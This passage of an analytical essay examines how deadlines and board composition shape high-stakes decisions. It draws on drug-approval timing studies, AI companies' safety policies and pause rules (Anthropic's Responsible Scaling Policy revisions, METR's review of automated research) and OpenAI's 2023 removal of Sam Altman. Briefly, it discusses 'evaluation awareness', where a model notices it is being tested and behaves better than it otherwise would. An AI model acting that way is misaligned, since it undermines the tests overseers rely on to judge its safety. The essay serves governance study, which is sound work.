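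A third analysis points to a moderate effect. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) describes research by Nicholas Downing and others on 222 drugs approved from 2001 through 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, these drugs had 123 safety events, nearly all of them boxed warnings or FDA safety notices. The rate was about 1.9 times as high for drugs approved near a deadline. But drugs with the shortest reviews had fewer events than the rest, which is consistent with easy drugs being approved quickly. The three samples overlap, so they are not independent tests. Together they suggest some deadline effect, probably closer to a doubling of risk than to the sevenfold figure for withdrawals.

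### December, month-ends and holidays

The FDA's legal deadlines carried a financial penalty, but dates without a penalty can apparently have a similar effect. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined 3,312 US drug approvals from between 1980 and 2016 and 4,871 approvals from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December had 15% of the US approvals and 21% of the others, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also rose in the last third of each month.

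As far as the researchers knew, no agency in the sample had a formal year-end quota. The FDA reports its output by a fiscal year that ends in September, so an official target would have produced a surge then. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and in the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries but not in the United States or Europe. These differences make it hard to attribute the surges to the drugs themselves, because regulators with different holidays review the same kinds of drug.

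Cohen, Gurun and Li found that drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved in the same year, in both the United States and the European Union. Month-end approvals had about 24% more in the United States but only 8% more in the EU. The reports are an imperfect measure, because a popular drug generates more of them than an equally dangerous drug that few people take. The difference remained when they adjusted for usage in the US data.

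Companies also don't seem to have timed risky applications to come up for review in a hurried December, which would have meant submitting standard applications in February and priority ones in June. US drugs due for a decision in December had no more adverse effects than others. The excess appeared among drugs that regulators actually approved that month. Regulators don't seem to have been saving the hardest cases for last, since December approvals were no more novel than others and had not spent unusually long under review.

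The researchers think that regulators hurry to clear their desks before a natural break. In years when December accounted for a larger share of approvals, each drug approved that month had more adverse reports. In the United States, each had 10% more for every nine-percentage-point increase in December's share. This is compatible with the workload effect in the 1972 simulation, although the drug data don't show whether the cause was too much work or a wish to improve a poor annual total.

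They also estimated the resulting harm. Regulators in the United States and the EU approved an average of 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug had about 1,200 adverse reports. A 20% increase would mean roughly 18,500 extra reports a year. Since 7.6% of US reports involve a death, this implies about 1,400 deaths. Other assumptions raised the estimate to as many as 9,000. These numbers are rough, because a report records a suspicion that a drug caused harm, and the calculation leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

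A more basic gap is that rejection dates were not public. Regulators might finish more work of every kind in December, including rejections. The surge in approvals alone therefore doesn't show that they became more lenient, and that claim depends on the adverse reports.

### The order of parole hearings

A study of parole hearings shows how the order of cases can make timing appear to affect decisions. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) reported that Israeli judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, and that the rate fell gradually to nearly zero before returning to about 65% after a food break. The data covered 1,112 rulings by eight judges over 50 days, according to the extract in Good Authority's *Jerome Frank vindicated*. Many people took the result to mean that hungry or tired judges refuse parole.

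Critics replied that the cases did not come up in random order. Suppose, for example, that judges always grant parole to 70% of prisoners with lawyers and 10% of those without. If nine in ten of the prisoners heard early have lawyers but only one in ten of those heard late do, the approval rate falls from 64% to 16% over the session, even though the judges' standard hasn't changed.

Sessions also varied in length because judges chose when to take breaks. National Geographic's *Justice is served, but more so after lunch* points out that the figures for the end of a session therefore rest on fewer cases. The choice of when to stop could also distort the comparison, for example if judges fitted in a few quick refusals before lunch but left a complicated request until afterwards.

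The drug studies are less vulnerable to this problem because researchers could check whether the surge moved when the deadline moved, and whether each country's surge matched its own holidays. Launch dates at AI companies are more like the judges' breaks, because the people who make the decision also choose the date.

### From a deadline to a lower standard

Bunching shows only that a date affects when people decide. If the bunched decisions also turn out worse than decisions in otherwise similar cases, the date probably affected the standard reviewers applied too. They may have accepted weaker evidence or stopped looking for evidence sooner. The timing test holds the evidence fixed, so it would detect only the acceptance of weaker evidence. A launch date that cuts testing from a month to a week can also influence a decision by leaving reviewers with less evidence of problems.

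This effect is narrower than the one the garbage-can model describes. The drug studies don't cover who attended meetings or show people carrying favorite solutions from one problem to the next, and a drug application can't move to another committee as a problem does in the simulation. FDA staff who hurried to protect the agency's funding were responding sensibly to a penalty, which fits the authority account at least as well. The December results are closer to the model because the date had no official significance, but they still concern haste more than chance encounters between people, problems and solutions.

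### Launch dates at AI companies

Most launch dates at AI companies are self-imposed, so the December surges are a closer parallel than the FDA's legal deadlines. Cohen, Gurun and Li say that hurried regulators approve drugs instead of rejecting them because an approval is visible at once and counts as output, while the harm it does may take years to appear. This may also apply to AI companies, since a model release is just as visible. But users can find a model's faults within days, which gives a company more reason to be careful than a drug regulator has.

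An AI company can also move its launch date, whereas December comes at a fixed time. If managers postpone the launches that worry them most, those that go ahead on schedule will look fairly safe, and a simple comparison would understate the effect of deadline pressure.

The small number of releases is a further difficulty. If companies later withdrew or restricted 10% of ordinary releases and 20% of rushed ones, a study would need about 200 releases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the twelve companies with published safety policies each released four major models a year, collecting 400 releases would take more than eight years, and by then we could learn little about the later models from the early ones. An effect as large as the sevenfold odds for drug withdrawals could be detected with about 50 releases, so a study could find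 a very strong influence of timing fairly soon but would probably miss a moderate one.

A useful dataset would have one row for every planned release, including those a company delayed or canceled. Without these, it would have the same gap as the drug data, which leave out rejections.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The first planned release date, every later change and the actual date | Shows whether the company kept to its schedule or moved a worrying launch |
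| Rivals' launches in the weeks before and after | Identifies pressure that the company did not choose |
| Days of testing, planned and completed | Shows whether the date cut the search for evidence short |
| Safety findings known at the time of the decision | Allows comparison of releases with similar evidence |
| The decision: release, restrict, delay or cancel | Shows which way the date pushed the company |
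| Later rollbacks, new restrictions and confirmed harm | Measures how the decision turned out |
| Number of users | Separates a dangerous model from a popular one |

The safety findings would be the hardest to score. Helping with cyberattacks and encouraging a user's delusions are different kinds of harm, and no common scale exists for combining them. Outside experts could rate each finding without seeing the release dates, so that knowing a release was rushed wouldn't bias their ratings. Rollbacks alone are a poor measure, because the company also decides whether to roll a model back, and that decision may depend on timing too.

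With such data, a researcher could compare releases that had similar test findings but different amounts of time pressure. The most informative cases would be those where a rival unexpectedly announced a launch shortly before a company's own decision. The rival's announcement couldn't have been a response to what the company's testers had found, so it would be hard to attribute a drop in testing time or a greater willingness to release to those findings. The researcher would still have to allow for the extra scrutiny that two competing launches attract, since more people looking for faults will find more of them.

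## Company documents: goals, participants and rules for a pause

Researchers cannot yet compare hundreds of AI releases as they have compared drug approvals, but AI companies publish charters and safety policies that set out who should hear evidence of danger, and when. Anthropic has disclosed an unusual amount because its plan to sell shares to the public required it to describe its finances, risks and who controls it. These documents also provide evidence on the earlier question of whether AI companies have the three properties of an organized anarchy.

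### Goals without agreed weights

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a legal duty beyond making money. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale, the company must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty does not specify how much weight each aim gets, so two boards could both fulfill it and still disagree, given the same test results, about whether to halt a training run.

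Anthropic has strong financial reasons to avoid a long pause. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. Four such quarters would bring in $67.2 billion, slightly less than the payments due. A long halt to releases would threaten the growth that is meant to cover these payments, but a delay of a few weeks would not, since Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at $131 billion.

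OpenAI's *Charter* (2018) gives an incomplete rule for settling such a conflict. OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-minded rival and start assisting it if the rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The suggested trigger was a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. Somebody would have to estimate that chance, and OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements.

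Conflicting aims don't make a company's preferences problematic if it has ranked them, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing implies a ranking. On his reading, the company will not slow down alone, and its core plan is to use AI to speed up AI research because it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This puts safety first only after the company's belief changes, which an outsider can't easily check. The companies' commercial aims are clear enough, but they have left vague how much they would give up for safety when the danger is uncertain, as it usually is when someone proposes a pause.

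### What the companies cannot measure

The model's condition of unclear technology fits better. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) quotes a warning in Anthropic's filing that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (CBS News) adds a warning that flaws passed from one model to its successors could be hard to find or fix. *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (The New Republic) includes another warning, that new abilities may come to light only after release. Companies write such passages partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they include remote possibilities as well as likely ones.

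The technical documents are more persuasive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, that their abilities might change suddenly with scale, and that "evaluation awareness" may be more common than the company thinks. A model with evaluation awareness notices that it is being tested. If it then behaves better than it would at work, passing the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave there.

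In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was finding one of its danger thresholds increasingly difficult to rule out, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. The threshold concerns AI that does AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 2026, the company has crossed it in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
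- AI progress is running, or Anthropic expects it to run, at double the rate without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, so a year at double the rate would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81.

METR tried to measure this in autumn 2026, with access to internal data and staff. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold of 2 lies well inside that range, so the measurements could support either answer. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"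 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by then.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based this on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the announcement, in the technical document for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, and called the judgment uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the announcement concerns the company's overall progress and the earlier judgment concerns a single model.

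In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it's "hard to say exactly how much". This uncertainty is almost exactly what Cohen and colleagues meant by an unclear technology.

Timing can still affect a decision based on such a measurement. Anthropic announced its determination in an amendment to its share filing, which had its own schedule and disclosure requirements. These may have forced the company to answer a question it could otherwise have left open for longer. But METR's report was new evidence and would explain the date equally well.

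### Who takes part

Fluid participation is the hardest property to find in documents, because they list offices but don't record who attended. People do move, as Anthropic's engineers did in November, and the company's filing lists the loss of key staff as a risk. Outsiders, such as the METR team, also come and go. Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, was both a subject and a reviewer of the main risk assessment in the August Risk Report, which includes Claude's review.

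Employees without a vote can also try to influence a decision from outside the meeting. A staff letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, two months before Amodei published an essay with almost the same title. The letter may have influenced him, or both may have used a phrase already in circulation.

Managers arranged most of the changes on purpose, so all of this is less haphazard than the 1972 theory describes. AI companies also have chief executives who can give orders and named officers who apply written thresholds, neither of which suggests anarchy. Inamizu's simulation showed that timing still has an influence in a hierarchy, but fewer people's absences could matter there. From the documents alone, an AI company looks most like an organized anarchy when it has to judge a danger that nobody can measure well, and much less like one in the rest of its business.

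### Who hears the evidence and who decides

A safety policy contains an access structure, which determines where people may raise a danger, and a decision structure, which determines who may act on it. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind rows below follow the 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting its safety rules, so the OpenAI row may become outdated.

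| Company | Who prepares the evidence | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In-house experts, with feedback from other staff | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Every three to six months, with extra analyses for some new models |
| OpenAI | An internal Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or someone he appoints | Before release, and before some internal uses |
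| Google DeepMind | Safety staff, with outside experts as needed | An internal governance council | When a model nears a dangerous capability, and before general release |

OpenAI has since added the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and the newer document as a way of applying parts of it to Californian and European law. The newer framework's processes cover models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally. European rules also require the company to consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

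The companies differ in who can overrule the decision. OpenAI's board may reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, approve a Risk Report and any plans that follow from it. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer.

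The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report only if "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger. If the two executives instead conclude that the risk is low in absolute terms, they can proceed without asking anyone else. Their choice of argument therefore determines whether they share control of the decision with the board and the trust.

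The trust can also generally elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, though this power works more slowly. The seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that together with the employees they could overrule the trust. Amodei makes the decision as chief executive, hears about it as a director and shares in the founders' voting majority, so a great deal depends on one busy person's attention.

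Anthropic's staff have two formal ways to raise a safety concern. They can comment on a draft Risk Report, or they can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they like, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't answer to that officer. The board receives a summary of these breach reports every quarter and prompt notice of any that prove well founded and serious. But an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous even though everyone has followed the rules has no breach to report. She can tell her manager or wait to comment on the next draft. If she waits, there may be no scheduled meeting to consider her concern for months, a situation the garbage-can model calls problem latency.

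The schedule could also leave a danger unpublished for about seven months. A Risk Report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may follow six months later, so a danger that staff discover just after the first report's cut-off date might not appear until the second. Anthropic must publish sooner, within 30 days, if it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed in public, but the policy sets no deadline for making that determination. If METR's central estimate is right, six months now bring as much progress as a year did recently.

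These limits apply to publication. The two executives can act on bad news on any day, and the August Risk Report describes a review before staff start using a model internally, so there is at least one regular occasion to consider evidence before the public release.

### When nobody decides

If a review never reaches a decision, for example because a meeting is canceled, the default applies. Work continues unless the rules require a sign-off, in which case it stops.

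Suppose a review fails to decide with probability *m*, and approves the work with probability *g* when it does decide. The work goes ahead with probability (1 − *m*)*g* if it needs a sign-off, and *m* + (1 − *m*)*g* if it continues by default. The default therefore raises the probability that the work goes ahead by *m*, whatever the evidence.

In the 1972 simulation, organizations with a hierarchy left 14% of their most important choices unmade. If the same share of meetings reached no decision (*m* = 14%) and 80% of the rest approved the work (*g* = 80%), work would go ahead 69% of the time under a sign-off rule and 83% of the time without one, because without the rule it would also go ahead after meetings that decided nothing.

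A default also determines who has to arrange the meeting. Under a sign-off rule, the managers who want to proceed with the model must find a date, assemble the right people and present a case. Without one, the worried engineers must do all this, and they usually have less control over when meetings happen. The side that has to arrange the meeting also bears the burden of proof, which shifted to the engineers on the night before the Challenger launch.

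### From a pledge to a permission

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A pause was supposed to be the default in that case, no matter who took part in the decision.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic argued that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. It said that if one company pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The policy now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it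 can't commit to following alone.

Anthropic must still delay in two cases, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated-research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, and it must delay until its own protections match theirs.

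Both duties depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals, and the company expects often to know too little to tell whether either duty applies. When it can't tell, it proceeds by default. This is why Anthropic could announce in November 2026 that it had met the threshold without the announcement requiring a pause.

The company clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and in its current policy it promises to "strongly consider" pausing even where no duty applies. A voluntary pause happens only if someone decides on it, so the outcome depends more on who is paying attention. As a partial safeguard, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and deployment decisions, but only those that count as "relevant."

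Anthropic's argument about competitors has some force. Executives have a strong reason to reinterpret a pledge when it binds if keeping it would give the lead to a less careful company. But the argument only supports letting Anthropic continue when rivals would otherwise overtake it, not when nobody has decided whether to stop. The company could have kept "stop" as the default and let its leaders publicly override it by citing a competitor. The approval rule for marginal-risk arguments is close to this, but the executives determine when it applies.

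OpenAI, by contrast, proposed in September 2026 that developers should need a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them, and Google DeepMind's 2025 framework already calls for one before the general release of a model that has reached a dangerous capability.

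Applying the requirement to training would make it take effect before release, while many choices are still open. A missing or late argument would stop the run. How much this changes would depend on when a run has to satisfy the requirement and who judges the argument. A company that sets its own checkpoints can place them before worrying results are likely to arrive. If the chief executive judges the argument, the decision structure stays the same, though he would now have to approve something in writing.

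A safety case also can't be better than the tests behind it. If models behave well because they recognize a test, even a well-organized safety case may rest on worthless results. The sign-off rule would still help in one respect, because reviewers who admitted they couldn't tell whether the results were sound would be withholding approval rather than failing to order a halt.

### Evaluators, auditors and laws

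Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Amodei proposed them in September 2026, and by November Anthropic had begun working with some. They would make decisions depend less on who happens to be available, because somebody whose job is to look for danger would be there even when others were traveling or dealing with an outage. They would also learn of warnings that never reached a meeting, which an outsider reading published reports can't. But their access doesn't give them a vote, so they can't overturn a decision to proceed by themselves.

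METR had deep access to Anthropic for its work in autumn 2026, which McCandlish described as separate from that of the embedded evaluators. METR could publish a conclusion about the threshold that differed from the company's, but Anthropic held the right to remove non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the researchers could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that the company redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them by arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but because of the redactions, readers must largely trust METR's judgment.

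In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). In the garbage-can model, a board committee is a new can intended for safety problems. Problems that fit no other agenda could go there, which should reduce latency. The committee's effect on a pause would depend on whether it can halt a training run or only advise, and whether it can meet early after an incident. If it meets only once a quarter, a company could train and release a model between meetings. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that found the committee inconvenient could weaken it.

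Anthropic already promises to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures. An audit law such as Illinois's makes audits mandatory. This should make managers more reluctant to skip a required meeting, since someone will later ask for the minutes. But an auditor who arrives months later can't stop the run, and a company that held every meeting on time would pass a procedural audit even if its decisions were terrible.

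National law could go further by setting the default. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety requirements based on model capabilities, and would support state laws until Congress acts. Amodei's five principles for legislation include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A requirement for every developer would largely remove the argument about competitors, at least within the country that passed it.

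For a pause, the most useful detail in such a law would be what triggers the hearing of evidence. A fixed date guarantees a hearing, but the drug studies suggest that people hurry as the date approaches. If an event triggered the hearing instead, such as a failed test or a planned increase in computing power, the hearing would take place when the danger arose. The law would also need a deadline for deciding whether the event had happened, because otherwise the uncertainty would just move to that earlier decision.

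### Rules that change when they bind

A company can rewrite its own rules, and the worry is that it will do so when they become inconvenient. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some of the changes fit that worry. In 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had led to rushed work. On 10 February 2026, it wrote that it was struggling to rule out that the automated-research threshold had been crossed. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the policy that would have required stronger safeguards if that threshold was crossed.

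Anthropic revised the threshold again on 8 July. The new wording clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools made that progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which had "proven difficult to operationalize". Readers can't tell from the text of such revisions whether a company is changing its thresholds because its technology is unclear and it is still learning, or because it wants to avoid them.

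Other changes were inconvenient for the company. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met a goal for testing its own safeguards almost three months early. In November, while it was trying to sell shares, it announced that it had met the revised threshold, though another revision might have been more comfortable. OpenAI's August rewrite followed an incident and came with tighter controls. METR observes that companies may update their safety policies as they learn more about the risks. A ban on rewriting would also keep bad rules in place.

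The objection is strongest when a company's leaders are determined to proceed. To change Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose the new text, the board must approve it after consulting the trust, and the company must publish both the text and a record of the changes. Executives who want a looser rule can do all this, but they can't easily do it during an 11 p.m. conference call, which is how Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation before the Challenger launch. A written rule therefore protects better against a chance outcome of one meeting than against a deliberate decision by the people in charge. A rule that only permits a pause protects against neither, because the company can decline to pause without changing its policy.

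The November determination will test one of these rules, which requires Anthropic to arrange a full outside review whenever a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. The reviewers would see everything the law allows. METR's experience suggests that the omissions will be large enough to meet the second condition. But Anthropic said it had met the capability threshold based on models it expects, and the rule applies only once the company concludes that a particular model has crossed that threshold.

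## The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman in 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who had the job back within five days. The directors weren't trying to pause anything. One of them, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, told an interviewer that the aim was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission" (Fortune (2023)). But the case is unusually well documented because many of the people involved later described it under oath.

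They did so in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who claimed that the company had abandoned its charitable purpose. KQED reported that the case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026 and that Musk lost. Most of the testimony comes from people with a stake in the dispute, two or more years after the events, so it is more reliable on dates and votes than on motives.

### From nine directors to six

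OpenAI's board once had nine members. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, counts five of them as loyal to Altman, including Altman. "Loyal" is Mowshowitz's judgment, and he openly sides with the directors who removed Altman. Three of the five then left and nobody replaced them: Shivon Zilis, who had worked for Musk; Reid Hoffman, an investor who had started a rival AI company; and Will Hurd, a former congressman.

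The remaining six board members were Altman; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; and three outside directors, Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and McCauley was a technology entrepreneur.

In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever recalled "rapid departures from the board for different reasons". Hurd apparently left for a political campaign. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes Toner's testimony that Altman wanted to give the campaign several hundred thousand dollars while still expecting Hurd to return to the board. These departures look like real fluid participation, since none seems to have had anything to do with removing Altman.

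The board's seats may have become vacant by coincidence, but they stayed vacant because the directors disagreed about who should control the board. The directors considered several AI safety experts, including Ajeya Cotra, who later worked on METR's review of Anthropic. According to Toner, Altman generally proposed people with more experience of commercial startups, delayed the process, and contributed to a deadlock. The New York Times article *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, as summarized by Willison, reported that the directors had been fighting for more than a year, partly over replacements.

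### Waiting for a majority

Sutskever said in his deposition that he had considered removing Altman for "at least a year". He rejected the word "planning" because removal hadn't seemed feasible. A lawyer asked what change on the board he had been waiting for, and he answered, "That the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam." After the departures, four of the six directors fitted that description.

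Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) gives a stronger version of Sutskever's trial testimony, in which he spent about a year collecting evidence for the board. His deposition makes this unlikely, because he said there that he had first discussed his concerns with the outside directors, and that one or all of them then asked him for supporting screenshots. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* also describes a year of thinking about concerns rather than gathering proof.

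In the garbage-can model's terms, Sutskever had a solution, removing Altman, before he had an opportunity to use it, like the advocates Kingdon describes who wait for a policy window. He recognized that the board departures, which he had not arranged, made the removal possible.

### How the complaints reached the directors

The outside directors depended on others to tell them what was happening inside the company. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. D'Angelo began asking about OpenAI's startup investment fund because other guests at a dinner had asked him about it. The board learned from the emails that followed that Altman owned the fund. If D'Angelo had missed that dinner, the board might have found out much later.

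Sutskever acted more deliberately, writing a 52-page memo. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had written down her own complaints about Altman's management in September 2022. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three outside directors, using a form of disappearing email. He feared that Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

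The four directors talked privately for weeks before the memo, according to Farrow and Marantz's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026). On 16 November they signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call the next day.

*Neuron Makers* quotes OpenAI's announcement, which referred to a "deliberative review process". Sutskever later testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had not checked Murati's information with the other people his memo named, and he didn't know whether the directors had. Sutskever had thought about the removal for a year, but the board as a whole seems to have had only weeks to examine the case for it.

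### The same votes on other boards

The timing test is whether the earlier, larger board would have removed Altman over the same complaints. The table is based on three assumptions: removal takes a simple majority, the four directors vote as they did, and everyone else supports Altman.

| Board | Votes for removal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nine directors, before the departures | 4 of 9 | Altman stays |
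| Six directors, as in November 2023 | 4 of 6 | Removal |
| The six plus one new supporter of Altman | 4 of 7 | Removal |
| The six plus two new supporters of Altman | 4 of 8 | Tie, so Altman stays |
| The six without D'Angelo | 3 of 5 | Removal |
| The six without D'Angelo and Toner | 2 of 4 | Tie, so Altman stays |

The last two rows are plausible. In April 2023, Altman and Brockman proposed that D'Angelo leave the board, citing conflicts of interest and communication problems. That autumn, after Toner published a paper that discussed criticism of OpenAI, Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave too, and at one point supported the idea. If both directors had left, the vote would have failed even with Sutskever voting for removal. Two additional directors friendly to Altman would also have been enough to protect him, so the deadlock over new members hurt him more than his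 opponents.

On the nine-member board, removal would have needed one more vote. If each of the three departed directors had an independent 20% chance of supporting it, the chance of getting at least one vote from them would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. At 10% each, it would be about 27%. Zilis was perhaps the most likely to support it. She testified that the "entire board" had expressed extreme concern about not hearing of ChatGPT's release in advance, and she recalled raising concerns about Altman internally a couple of times, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. But she also considered Altman a friend and sent him a supportive message after the removal. Her testimony also warrants some caution because she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

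These probabilities assume that somebody would have called for a vote. Sutskever's testimony makes that doubtful, because he held back while he thought the majority was against him. The earlier board would probably not have removed Altman, mainly because it might never have considered the question.

An earlier episode is consistent with this. In 2021, according to three unnamed people quoted by the New York Times, a senior scientist who later left to form Anthropic went to the board with other researchers and tried to push Altman out, but failed. The comparison is loose because their complaints may have been different or weaker, and the board had some different members in 2023.

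### Accumulated evidence

The directors describe a gradual loss of trust. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behavior involving Altman's candor and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). McCauley said that "smaller interactions" had given her real doubts about whether she could trust him (Courthouse News). Altman told the court that he had not been trying to deceive the board (California Insider).

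Under questioning, McCauley agreed that six matters had contributed to the decision:

- The board heard nothing about ChatGPT before its release.
- Altman had said that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- A test of GPT-4 in India went ahead without that board's review, and Altman did not disclose this.
- The search for new directors had failed to add an AI safety expert.
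- Altman had claimed that McCauley wanted Toner off the board.
- He had also claimed that the legal department saw no need for a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo.

The first two items date from the winter of 2022, when the board still had more members. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Toner later found the safety board had approved only one of the three enhancements. The last two items date from the autumn of 2023, so the evidence changed over time. If accumulated evidence explains the removal, these late complaints pushed the directors past a threshold, and they would have removed Altman at about that time whatever the size of the board.

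That reading explains the outside directors' votes fairly well, but not why Sutskever went to them when he did. Toner called his approach to them the starting point, and said that his concerns and Murati's had materially strengthened the board's own. Sutskever brought his complaints to the directors once he thought they could act on them, so the departures affected the evidence as well as the votes. The timing test treats evidence and attendance as separate, but a board with different members would probably have seen less evidence.

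I think the most plausible account combines the two. The complaints were substantial enough to persuade four directors, and Sutskever chose a moment when four votes could remove Altman. Chance had its largest effect earlier, when three people left the board for their own reasons.

### Five days

The four directors removed both Altman and Brockman from the board, so they held all the remaining votes. OpenAI's board belonged to a nonprofit, so neither the staff nor Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion that year, could outvote them.

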